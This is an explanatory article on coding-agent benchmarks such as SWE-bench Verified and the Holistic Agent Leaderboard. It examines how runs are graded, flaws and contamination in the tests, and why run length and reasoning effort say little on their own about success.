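# Long coding tasks for AI agents: how they are tested, and what the length of a run says about success

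## What a coding-agent test records and what "long" can mean

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and continues until it stops or is stopped. Companies and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of software tasks with a set way of scoring each attempt. The tasks range from repairs of a line or two to projects that take an agent many hours. Benchmark owners publish a score for each agent, and many now also report how many steps the agent took and how much text it processed. These figures alone can't show that an agent succeeded because it worked for longer, or that a long run is a sign of trouble, though readers tend to draw one of these conclusions.

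### From prompt to grade

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, checks that new usernames contain only permitted characters. Robert Grosse reported a flaw in this check in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the start of the text, the brackets list the permitted characters and `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted usernames that ended with a line break. Grosse proposed `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, where `\Z` matches only at the very end, and called the change trivial. It affects two lines, one in each of two validators.

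This bug is task django-11099 in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs from real open-source projects that human reviewers have checked. In a copy of the SWE-bench data on Hugging Face, each task's record includes a problem statement (here Grosse's report) and a base commit, the exact state of the repository before the repair. It also includes the patch the project's developers used to fix the bug, a second patch that adds tests, and two lists of test names. The agent gets the problem statement and the repository at the base commit, but the developers' patch and the new tests stay with the grader.

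Before the run starts, the testing software puts the snapshot in a container, an isolated computing environment with the versions of Python and the libraries that the project needs. The documentation for *swe bench verified mini agentic* in EvalScope, a testing toolkit, describes a separate container for each task. The model uses shell commands there to explore and edit the code, then prints its changes as a patch.

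A language model only produces text. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is the software that turns this text into actions. It gives the model instructions and tools, executes the model's requests and selects what the model sees next. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" always measures the model and harness together. A tool call is one request by the model to act, such as reading a file, editing code or running tests. A step is one round of model output, which usually includes one or more tool calls.

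*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) reprints parts of the run of one agent, System A, on the Django bug. In its first step, the agent reasoned that the file validators.py should be in the folder contrib/auth and searched there. The search returned an error because the folder is one level further down. The agent later found the file and changed the patterns on lines 10 and 20. It also wrote three small test scripts. Two failed because they lacked Django's settings. The third tested the patterns directly and confirmed that they now rejected a name with a line break at the end. The agent then submitted its work.

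The trajectory of such a run is the full record of its reasoning, actions and results, in order. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write it as a sequence of triples, (t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ), where each triple holds the thought, action and result of one step, and n is the number of steps. System A's trajectory for a two-line change is 98,806 characters long.

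Two settings influence how far a run goes. Reasoning effort, with levels such as low, high or max, controls how much the model thinks and works before it finishes. At a low level, a model might correct the two patterns immediately and submit, while at a high level it might first reproduce the bug and afterwards run a large part of Django's test suite. The budget is the benchmark's limit on each run's time, steps, tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads and writes) or money. In mini-swe-agent, a small open-source harness, a run ends when the model prints a completion marker or reaches its cost or step limit, according to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025). If a reply is badly formatted or a command takes too long, the harness adds the error message to the conversation and the run continues.

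The grader then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests, according to PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, the documentation of a training framework. Fail-to-pass tests, which the agent has not seen, fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. A later copy of Django's test file, distributed by Debian, has a test of this sort that gives both validators a username ending in a line break and requires an error. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and must still pass after it. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) lists the pass-to-pass tests for another Django task, all of which check that Django still reads dates, times and durations correctly. The run passes only if both groups pass.

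This verdict doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its patch or on the patch's exact wording. Django settled on `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` rather than a version starting with `\A` because, as a developer explained in the discussion under Grosse's report, `^` and `\A` behave alike here. Tests that check only which usernames are accepted give the same result for both versions.

### Five quantities that all go by the name of length

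Human-time length is the time a skilled person needs for a task. For the username bug, this is probably a matter of minutes. A task's human-time length does not depend on how long an agent runs. The research organization METR bases a measure of AI capability on human-time length.

The number of required stages is the number of pieces of work that no route to the solution can skip. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts single actions, defining a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal solver needs. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has H* = 8, however many attempts an agent makes. By this count, the username bug needs only a handful of actions: finding the file, correcting two patterns and submitting.

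Depth of dependency is the longest chain of stages in which each stage needs the result of the one before. Fixing ten unrelated spelling mistakes in ten files takes ten stages but has a depth of one. Changing the layout of a database, then the code that reads it, then the page that displays the result takes only three stages but has a depth of three, and a mistake in the database layout spoils everything after it. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its tests by grouping tasks into scenarios of one to five, presented in order, with the results of earlier tasks affecting later ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* uses "depth" differently, to mean nested sub-goals and conditional branches, so a purely sequential job has a depth of one however long the chain.

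The number of steps an agent takes is a property of the run, not the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the realized horizon from the required one, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. It describes an agent in a simulated software company that took 98 actions over 22 minutes. The agent had sent a question to the wrong colleague, and for the last 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The amount of work in a step also varies. An agent that opens ten files with parallel tool calls takes one step, while an agent that opens them one after another takes ten.

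Token counts measure the volume of text, but sources differ in what they include. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, lists tokens for thinking, tool calls, tool output and the final message separately in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Bouzenia and Pradel add up the thought, the action and the whole input at every step. Including the input makes a large difference. *Spine* (2026), a paper on context for coding agents, distinguishes the interaction history, the record of everything so far, from the model context, the text the harness puts into one call. If a harness resends the entire history each time and every step adds 1,000 tokens to it, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps and about 5 million over 100. Twice as many steps then use about four times as many tokens. This relation no longer holds if the harness summarizes old material. *The Horizon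 Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) therefore treats the number of steps a task requires as independent of how much text a model can take in at once.

These quantities can differ in ordinary work. A recursive `chmod` command changes the access permissions of every file below a folder in one step, even if there are hundreds. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives an example of an error with this command. The user wanted new permissions on all files "except those of mine", but the agent applied the command to everything. A correct run would have been longer, because the agent would first have had to find out who owned each file.

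A simple task can also produce a long run. A one-line fix can take fifty steps if, for example, the test scripts for the username bug keep crashing for lack of settings, as two of System A's did, and the agent tries one workaround after another. The run gets longer, but the task stays the same size. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* says that an agent that performs 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part of it is failing at a short task.

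### How a run becomes a score

Tests are the natural way to grade code because they are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can also be brittle. Anthropic reports a case where a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests checked for it in one particular folder, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic advises giving each task a reference solution that passes every grader, which at least proves that the task is solvable.

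All-or-nothing grading suits a two-line repair, but on a task with many stages it gives an agent that finished nine parts out of ten the same score as one that did nothing. Some benchmarks therefore give partial credit by grading each subtask separately and reporting the share that the agent completed. How much a mistake lowers the score then depends on whether the subtasks rely on each other. One failure among ten independent subtasks lowers the score by a tenth, but if each subtask requires the one before it, failing the second can lower the score by nine tenths. Two agents of similar skill may therefore get very different scores.

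Rubrics are lists of criteria that cover qualities tests miss. In AgencyBench, Li and colleagues convert rubric results to percentages, so meeting 6 out of 10 criteria scores 60%, the threshold for a pass. Scripts check the criteria that have a definite answer. Language models judge others, such as the look of a game, from the code and screenshots. Model judges are flexible, but their verdicts on the same work can vary, and Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human graders.

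The Django bug shows what a rubric can add. Johnson and Helm had a language model write one from the problem statement, with six headings (understanding, localization, reproduction, editing, verification, final state). They use it to summarize runs, not to grade them. A language model also wrote the summaries, one for System A and one for a second agent, System B. Both agents made the same change to the same two lines, so tests of the validators' behavior would give the same result for both. But System B had compared the old pattern with the new one, ran the 494 tests of Django's authentication suite, and left no other files behind. System A never ran the existing suite and submitted its three test scripts along with the fix. A reviewer at a software company would care about these differences. But the rubric's entry on editing specifies `\A` and `\Z` exactly, so a judge who applied it strictly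 would mark down the fix that Django's own developers chose.

With any grader, one run per task gives a noisy result. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a small early difference can send a run down another path. An agent might succeed in 90% of runs on one task and 50% on another, but a single run shows only success or failure. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. If the true success rate is p on each of n tasks, and each task is run once, the standard error of the average (the typical size of its chance error) is √(p(1−p)/n). With 500 tasks and p at 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of three points between two agents may well be luck. Running every task five times would reduce the standard error to 1 point. With 50 tasks and one run of each, it is 7 points, and benchmarks of very long tasks tend to be small because every run is expensive.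 Johnson and Helm note that even for existing agent benchmarks, one full evaluation regularly costs more than $2,000.

Owners who repeat runs can report different measures. The pass rate is the share of runs that meet the success criterion. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%, so a headline score is hard to interpret without its definition.

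### Relating length to success

Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise together, or when one tends to fall as the other rises. The usual coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If failed runs on a benchmark have more steps than successful ones, length correlates with failure. The coefficient would be the same whether long runs caused failure by using up the agent's context, trouble with the task made runs longer, or something else caused both.

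That last possibility is confounding, most obviously by task difficulty. Bouzenia and Pradel treat the length of a trajectory as a reflection of how complex the task is, and agents also fail more often on complex tasks. In an invented example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each. On the easy one, nine runs pass after 12 steps and one fails after 8. On the hard one, two pass after 60 steps and eight fail after 50. Over all twenty runs, the failures average 45 steps and the successes 21, even though the failures were shorter than the successes on each task. Comparing several runs by the same agent on the same task, rather than runs across tasks, removes this distortion.

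Censoring is the loss of information when a budget cuts a run off. Of the agents that Bouzenia and Pradel study, RepairAgent can take at most 40 steps and OpenHands at most 100. A RepairAgent run that reaches the limit is recorded as 40 steps long and usually as a failure. Without the limit, it might have taken 45 steps or 400, and it might have passed. Average lengths for hard tasks are therefore too low. Where only submitted work can pass, the limit also helps create a link between long runs and failure.

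So far researchers have only observed how long the runs were, but they can also experiment. They might run the same agent on the same tasks at low and high reasoning effort, or with limits of 50 and 200 steps, and randomly assign a setting to each run. Task difficulty is then equal in both groups, so a difference in pass rate larger than the noise must come from the setting. It may not come from length itself, because a higher effort level changes several things about how the model works, including the number of steps it takes.

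Researchers can also vary the length of the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* does this by inserting necessary steps into a task and by joining independent tasks into one. Success rates should fall in such an experiment even if long runs create no problems of their own. If every stage must succeed, and each does so 99% of the time independently of the others, an agent would complete a ten-stage task 90% of the time and a hundred-stage task only 37% of the time. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers predict in advance, from an agent's performance on short pieces of work, how it will do on the whole, and report the difference between prediction and result, called the horizon residual. Without the residual, a fall in success on longer tasks is evidence of how agents will fare on long jobs in practice, but it does not show why they fail, and even the residual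 does not identify the cause.

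## SWE-bench Verified: failed runs are longer overall but shorter on the same task

Several studies of run length use SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that contains the username bug. Developers who submit an agent to its leaderboard publish the trajectories along with the score, so researchers can compare thousands of runs on the same 500 tasks. The tasks have known defects, though, which affect what a recorded failure means.

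### From GitHub issues to 500 tasks

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from issues that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved on GitHub. Each issue had a matching pull request, a proposed change to the code, which contained the repair and new tests for it. The benchmark could therefore use the existing issues as tasks and the existing tests to grade solutions, so nobody had to write new ones.

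But the developers wrote those tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to phase out the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose. An agent that made the setting work would fail.

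To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how unfair its tests were, and a rating of 2 or more from any of them excluded the task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as it could that would take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random.

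Only 45 of the 500 tasks are in that longer group, and 196 should take a developer less than 15 minutes. So when an agent needs 100 steps on this benchmark, it is usually working on a task that a developer could finish quickly. The screening also roughly doubled the score of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, from 16% on the original benchmark with its best harness to 33.2% on Verified. Scores rose within each band of difficulty too, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

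### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. On February 23, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

One reason was flawed tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of the code that the description never mentions. For instance, the tests for one repair to pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't give that name, so a working repair that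 uses another one crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for more than the description asks. For example, a task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws. Since OpenAI audited only tasks that gave o3 trouble, the rate of flaws among the other 362 is probably much lower.

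The other reason was contamination, meaning that tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than the task number of the username bug, produced the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. A model that has seen the fix in training can go straight to the two lines, so a short successful run may reflect recall rather than efficient searching.

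OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks built in a similar way, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check judged 200 of Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a panel of engineers put the number at 249.

When a test is flawed, some of the runs counted as failed contain correct repairs. These runs may resemble successful ones in length and structure, which would obscure any difference between the two groups. The trajectories are still useful for comparing how agents behave, but their pass/fail labels are not fully reliable.

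### For each agent, failures are longer

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs by the agents OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark. In all six combinations of agent and benchmark, failed runs were longer on average, by 12.6% (SWE-agent on Lite) to 82.5% (OpenHands on Verified).

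Majgaonkar and colleagues counted each thought, action and result separately, so one turn can add three events to the total. OpenHands averaged 54 events in its successes on Verified and 99 in its failures. The failures also varied twice as much in length. Because some ended quickly and others ran very long, Majgaonkar and colleagues suggested that monitoring runs and stopping them early could save computing on attempts that would fail. However, the longest OpenHands run had between 295 and 297 events in every group of successes or failures. A limit of 100 turns would produce such a ceiling, so the true gap between successes and failures could be wider than the recorded one.

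Longer runs also succeed less often in other collections of runs. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes how to train coding agents, reports that success rates fell as the number of turns rose in four sets of training tasks. The pattern also appears outside bug repair. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) gave agents 720 questions about 15 Python projects, such as where the code uses a certain setting. They tested two designs, each with four models. In one, the agent searched a prebuilt index of the code. In the other, a planning agent sent a second agent to explore the files and report back.

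With both designs, the share of correct answers fell as the number of tool calls rose. The very shortest runs of the two-agent design also did badly, mostly because they had stalled before doing any real work. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues point out that harder questions both need more searching and get worse answers, and they do not conclude that making more tool calls causes worse answers.

The comparison uses the same questions and models for both designs, so difficulty can't explain the difference in accuracy. With Gemini 3 Flash, the two-agent design averaged 44.6 tool calls per question and answered 39.7% correctly, while the index design averaged 8.6 calls and answered 89.3% correctly. But the designs also work differently. In 41.8% of the two-agent design's failures, the handover between the agents had gone wrong, which making fewer tool calls would not have fixed.

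### On the same task, solvers take more steps

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) tried to separate run length from task difficulty. They collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the 500 Verified tasks. The agents combined eight harnesses with 14 language models, and their scores ranged from 15.1% to 79.2%. Nearly every agent attempted every task.

The first comparison was between each agent's failed and successful runs across all tasks, as in earlier studies but on a larger scale. Failed runs were longer on average for all 19 agents, by between 14.0% (OpenHands with GPT-5) and 111.9% (SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter open model). In random pairs of one failed and one successful run by the same agent, the failed run is longer 59% to 78% of the time, depending on the agent (converted from the paper's effect sizes, leaving out ties), so an alarm based on length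 alone would often flag successful runs.

They then held the task fixed. Of the 500 tasks, all the agents solved 29 and none solved 55. The other 416 had at least one success and one failure, and on each of these Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the average length for the agents that solved it with the average for those that didn't. Now the successes were longer. Solvers averaged 44.0 steps and the others 39.6, and the solvers took more steps on 263 of the tasks, or 63%. (The paper calls the successful runs 10.0% longer. By these averages they are 11% longer, and 10% is how much shorter the failures are.)

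Both results can hold at once because task difficulty confounds the first comparison. A variant of the earlier invented example, now with ten agents that each attempt an easy task and a hard one, shows how:

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 9 runs of 20 steps | 1 run of 16 steps |
| Hard task | 2 runs of 60 steps | 8 runs of 50 steps |
| Average over both | 27.3 steps | 46.2 steps |

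Nine of the eleven successes come from the easy task, so the average for success, (9 × 20 + 2 × 60) / 11 = 27.3, is close to the easy task's level. Eight of the nine failures come from the hard task, so the average for failure, (16 + 8 × 50) / 9 = 46.2, is close to the hard task's level. In their second method, Mehtiyev and Assunção average the gaps within each task, here 4 and 10, so the mix of easy and hard tasks no longer matters.

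This explanation depends on harder tasks having longer runs. In the real data, all 19 agents tended to have longer runs on tasks that fewer agents solved. The rank correlation, which compares the order of tasks by success rate with their order by run length, ranged from −0.13 to −0.57 across the agents.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) describes a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments in 700 patients, in which the treatment with the higher overall success rate turned out to be worse once researchers took stone size into account. The case of the coding agents is a little different, because one comparison looks at the same agent across different tasks, while the other looks at different agents on the same task.

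### Why the longer successes may have little to do with length

Comparing runs on the same task controls for the task's difficulty but not for the agent's ability. On any one task, most successful runs come from strong agents and most failed runs come from weak ones. If strong agents tend to take more steps, successful runs will be longer even if running longer doesn't help any agent succeed.

This effect alone could produce a gap of the size observed. For example, there might be five strong agents that always take 48 steps and solve 80% of tasks, and five weak agents that always take 36 steps and solve 40%. On a typical task, four strong and two weak agents would succeed, averaging (4 × 48 + 2 × 36) / 6 = 44 steps. One strong and three weak agents would fail, averaging (48 + 3 × 36) / 4 = 39. These are almost exactly the published averages, even though each agent's runs all have the same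 length and so length can't affect its success. The example doesn't prove that this happened, but the data can't rule it out.

The 416 tasks are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same 19 agents supply the runs for all of them. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about twice in a billion times, but that calculation treats each task as independent evidence. A different set of agents could give a different result. On the much longer tasks of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), for example, runs that used fewer tokens than others on the same task passed more often. The pass rate was 11.3% for the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens and 8.3% for the fifth that used the most.

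Each agent also attempted each task only once, and the outcome of a single attempt depends heavily on luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents built from three open models ten times on every Verified task, for a total of 60,000 runs. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Two runs of an agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, even with the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice.

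One of these agents, DeepSWE-preview in a harness called R2E-Gym, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. On about 37% of tasks, then, it passed some attempts and failed others. If each agent tries each task only once, many of the "solvers" and "non-solvers" might therefore swap places if the developers ran their agents again.

Usually the agent ends a run when it believes it has finished, so the length of the run depends partly on how the work went. Bouzenia and Pradel's study of 120 trajectories includes two agents with different stopping rules. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a repair or reaches its limit of 40 steps, which makes its failures longer than its successes. Its successes averaged 22 steps and its failures 40, so practically every failure ran to the limit. AutoCodeRover stops as soon as it has applied a patch, without running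 tests. It averaged six steps, with little difference between successes and failures.

Cost or step limits probably also explain part of the largest gap in Mehtiyev and Assunção's list. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes what appears to be the agent with that gap, SWE-agent with the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In that paper, these limits ended more than half of the agent's unsuccessful runs, often before it had changed any source code. More than a quarter of its trajectories contained a repetitive sequence of ten or more actions, compared with fewer than 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same harness.

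An agent's decision about when to submit can also make successful runs longer than failed ones on the same task. An agent that submits its first idea without testing it has a short run and a higher risk of failure. One that tests its patch, finds a mistake and corrects it has a longer run and a better chance of success. The chance improves because of the correction, not the extra steps themselves, so telling the first agent to continue for another 20 steps would help only if it used them to find its mistake.

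*Skywork-SWE* (2025) reports that raising one agent's limit from 10 to 100 turns lifted its score on Verified from 28.2% to 38.0%, with most of the gain coming from the first increases. A higher limit helps an agent that would otherwise run out of turns before finishing. This result doesn't tell us whether a run that ended at turn 60 had a better chance of success than one that ended at turn 40.

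### The same agent, several times on the same task

Repeated runs keep both the agent and the task the same. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in the same harness, OpenHands, four times on every Verified task. They ranked each model's four runs on each task by cost. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

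The cheapest run was slightly less accurate than the next cheapest, perhaps because it had skipped something, and accuracy leveled off after that. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, which Bai and colleagues interpret as going back and forth without progress.

Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to a fair test of whether an agent's longer runs do better. Within a task, longer runs were neither clearly worse, as the pooled averages suggest, nor steadily better, as the comparison of solvers and non-solvers suggests. However, the study measures cost, which is not the same as the number of steps, and its ranking discards the size of the differences. It also observed costs rather than assigning them, so a run may have become expensive because it got into trouble. The extra work may then have rescued some runs that would otherwise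 have failed, while others still failed at greater expense.

Researchers need to compare runs on the same task because tasks that people rate as equally hard can still differ a lot in difficulty for an agent. In the same data, the benchmark's labels for how long a developer would need correlated only weakly with the number of tokens agents used (rank correlation 0.32). Of the tasks labeled as taking less than 15 minutes, 6.7% consumed more tokens than the average task labeled as taking over an hour.

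Token use also depended heavily on the model. Some models consistently used more than others, both on the 230 tasks that all eight solved and on the 100 that all eight failed. When one model uses more tokens than another, the difference may therefore have nothing to do with the task.

### What agents do before the first edit

Agents can work very differently in runs of nearly equal length. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that used the same harness, SWE-agent, to try to fix a one-line bug in how Django rounds decimal numbers. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and passed. The agent using GPT-4 took 36 steps. It found the right file, made repeated edits with 28 syntax errors in total, never ran the project's tests and failed.

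To see whether such differences matter in general, Mehtiyev and Assunção coded each step by its type and result, for example an edit that caused a syntax error or a test that passed. They then compared the habits of the 19 agents with their scores:

| Habit of the agent | Rank correlation with its score |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
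| Spending more of the run on testing and checking | +0.50 |

Agents that read before editing did better. The lowest-scoring agent, Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent, typically started editing at once, while agents with Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the best, waited about nine steps. Success depended less consistently on checking. For example, an agent using the Trae harness and ByteDance's Doubao model solved 78.5% of the tasks, though only 0.1% of its steps were checks.

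These correlations don't show causation, and they cover only 19 agents. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8. The agents also aren't independent, since 12 of them use one of two harnesses and several share a language model. The obvious third factor is model quality. Changing the model within SWE-agent moved the score by as much as 51.5 percentage points, and newer models may both read more before they edit and write better repairs. If so, forcing Claude 3 Opus to read for nine steps before editing would not make it a strong agent.

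These data come closest to an experiment where the same model was run in two harnesses. SWE-agent gives the model about 350 characters of instructions, while OpenHands gives it 5,602, describing an eight-phase workflow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands. The newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored 66.6% and 70.4%. Perhaps the detailed workflow helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one, but the two harnesses also have different tools, and the submissions date from different times.

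Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitoring system could flag early editing within the first ten steps, before a run has cost much, whereas total length is known only once the run ends. But they also found that each agent started every task in much the same way, regardless of the size of the repair. The flag would therefore mark nearly all of Claude 3 Opus's runs, including the 15% that succeed, and miss nearly all of a careful agent's runs, including the ones that fail. It would be better at identifying weak agents, which are already known from their scores, than at identifying runs that are likely to fail.

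More recent work also gives reason for caution about any single habit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which covers 21 models with five runs per task, measured how often successful runs backtracked, meaning that they moved away from the solution and had to return. Gemini 3.1 Pro backtracked the second most of all the models and GPT-5.4 very little (1.3%), yet they solved similar shares of the tasks, 80.8% and 80.2% respectively. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) uses the structure of trajectories to find where failed runs depart from successful ones, but does not establish what caused a given failure. It calls for studies that change an agent's prompts, memory or tools and observe the effect.

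### Small repairs that no agent made

Of the 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, 12 need a change of only two to eight lines in one file. The human reviewers had estimated that four of these would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

One task concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution Mac screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display and keeps the original value separately. When a user saved a figure with Python's pickle format, matplotlib stored the doubled value, so the resolution went from 200 to 400 to 800 as the user repeatedly saved and reloaded the figure. The developers' three-line fix stores the original value instead. The best agent worked for 61 steps, found the right file and understood the doubling. It then tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files that handle the display,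 and failed.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found similar errors of judgment in ten of the 12 cases. The best agents always found the file that the developers had changed, but they fixed the symptom rather than the cause, or misjudged how far the fix should reach. In another case the agent abandoned a correct fix, and in the last it lacked knowledge of the typesetting system TeX. If this diagnosis is right, more steps of the same kind would not have helped.

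Another possible explanation is that some of the 12 never-solved tasks have faulty tests that reject reasonable repairs. OpenAI reported such tests in the benchmark, and tasks that every agent fails are a likely place to find them. The never-solved tasks had an average of 2.42 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 1.24 for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. More tests could mean a subtler bug or more chances for an unstated requirement. However, three of the 12 have only one such test, so the number of tests can't explain all of the failures.

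The agents used only slightly more computing than average on the tasks that none of them solved. These 55 tasks make up 11% of the benchmark and took 12.4% of the agents' total computing.

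## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: experiments in which more reasoning did not raise scores

The SWE-bench studies measured how long agents happened to work. Researchers can also run the same model at higher and lower reasoning settings and compare the scores. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, made 36 such comparisons with models of that year. In 21 of them, the higher setting scored no better than the lower one.

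### Nine benchmarks and one testing system

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a project based at Princeton University that tests agents on coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. For its paper, the team tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The two coding benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified Mini, which is a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and USACO, which has 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad programming contest.

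Before HAL, most groups tested different models with different software, so their scores were hard to compare. HAL runs every agent through one testing program, which records each call to the model and adds up the cost. Each agent keeps its own harness inside this program. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the team used SWE-agent, which specializes in repairing code, and a generalist harness that also works on other benchmarks.

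For three Claude models (3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard compared runs without reasoning to runs at "high" effort, which allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it compared low effort with high. OpenAI doesn't publish what those levels mean, so "high" may mean very different amounts of reasoning for o4-mini and the Claude models. Within each comparison, the model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

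### Seventeen scores fell and fifteen rose

The paper's result tables give this breakdown of what happened at the higher setting:

| Benchmarks | Fell | Level | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (coding) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| USACO (coding) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Three science benchmarks | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Three web benchmarks | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 17 | 4 | 15 |

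Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in 17 of 36 comparisons, raised it in 15 and left it unchanged in four. The average change was a gain of 0.4 percentage points, so the data show no consistent effect in either direction. On coding alone, four scores fell, four rose and one stayed level. The abstract and the conference version (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) say that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but that majority of 21 includes the four ties.

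On SWE-bench Verified Mini, scores with more and less reasoning never differed by more than two of the 50 tasks. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain or loss of several points. The choice of harness mattered far more than reasoning effort. At low effort, o4-mini solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 6% in the generalist harness. At high effort, it solved 50% and 2%, respectively.

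Among the coding benchmarks, reasoning effort had a large effect only on USACO, where o4-mini went from 30.9% at low effort to 58.0% at high. That difference is well beyond what chance would explain on 307 problems. A contest problem contains everything the solver needs, so perhaps a model can get further by thinking alone than it can in an unfamiliar repository.

Even this result has changed. The current leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*, lists 53.1% and 64.8% for the same two settings in the same harness, so the gap has shrunk from 27 points to 12. The low-effort score changed by 22 points between the two versions, more than the difference between effort settings in 35 of the 36 comparisons.

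### What an assigned setting can and can't tell us

HAL compares the two effort settings on the same tasks, so task difficulty doesn't confound its comparisons as it does in the SWE-bench data. The comparisons also rule out reverse causation, because getting stuck makes an agent take more steps but can't change an effort setting that the researchers chose beforehand.

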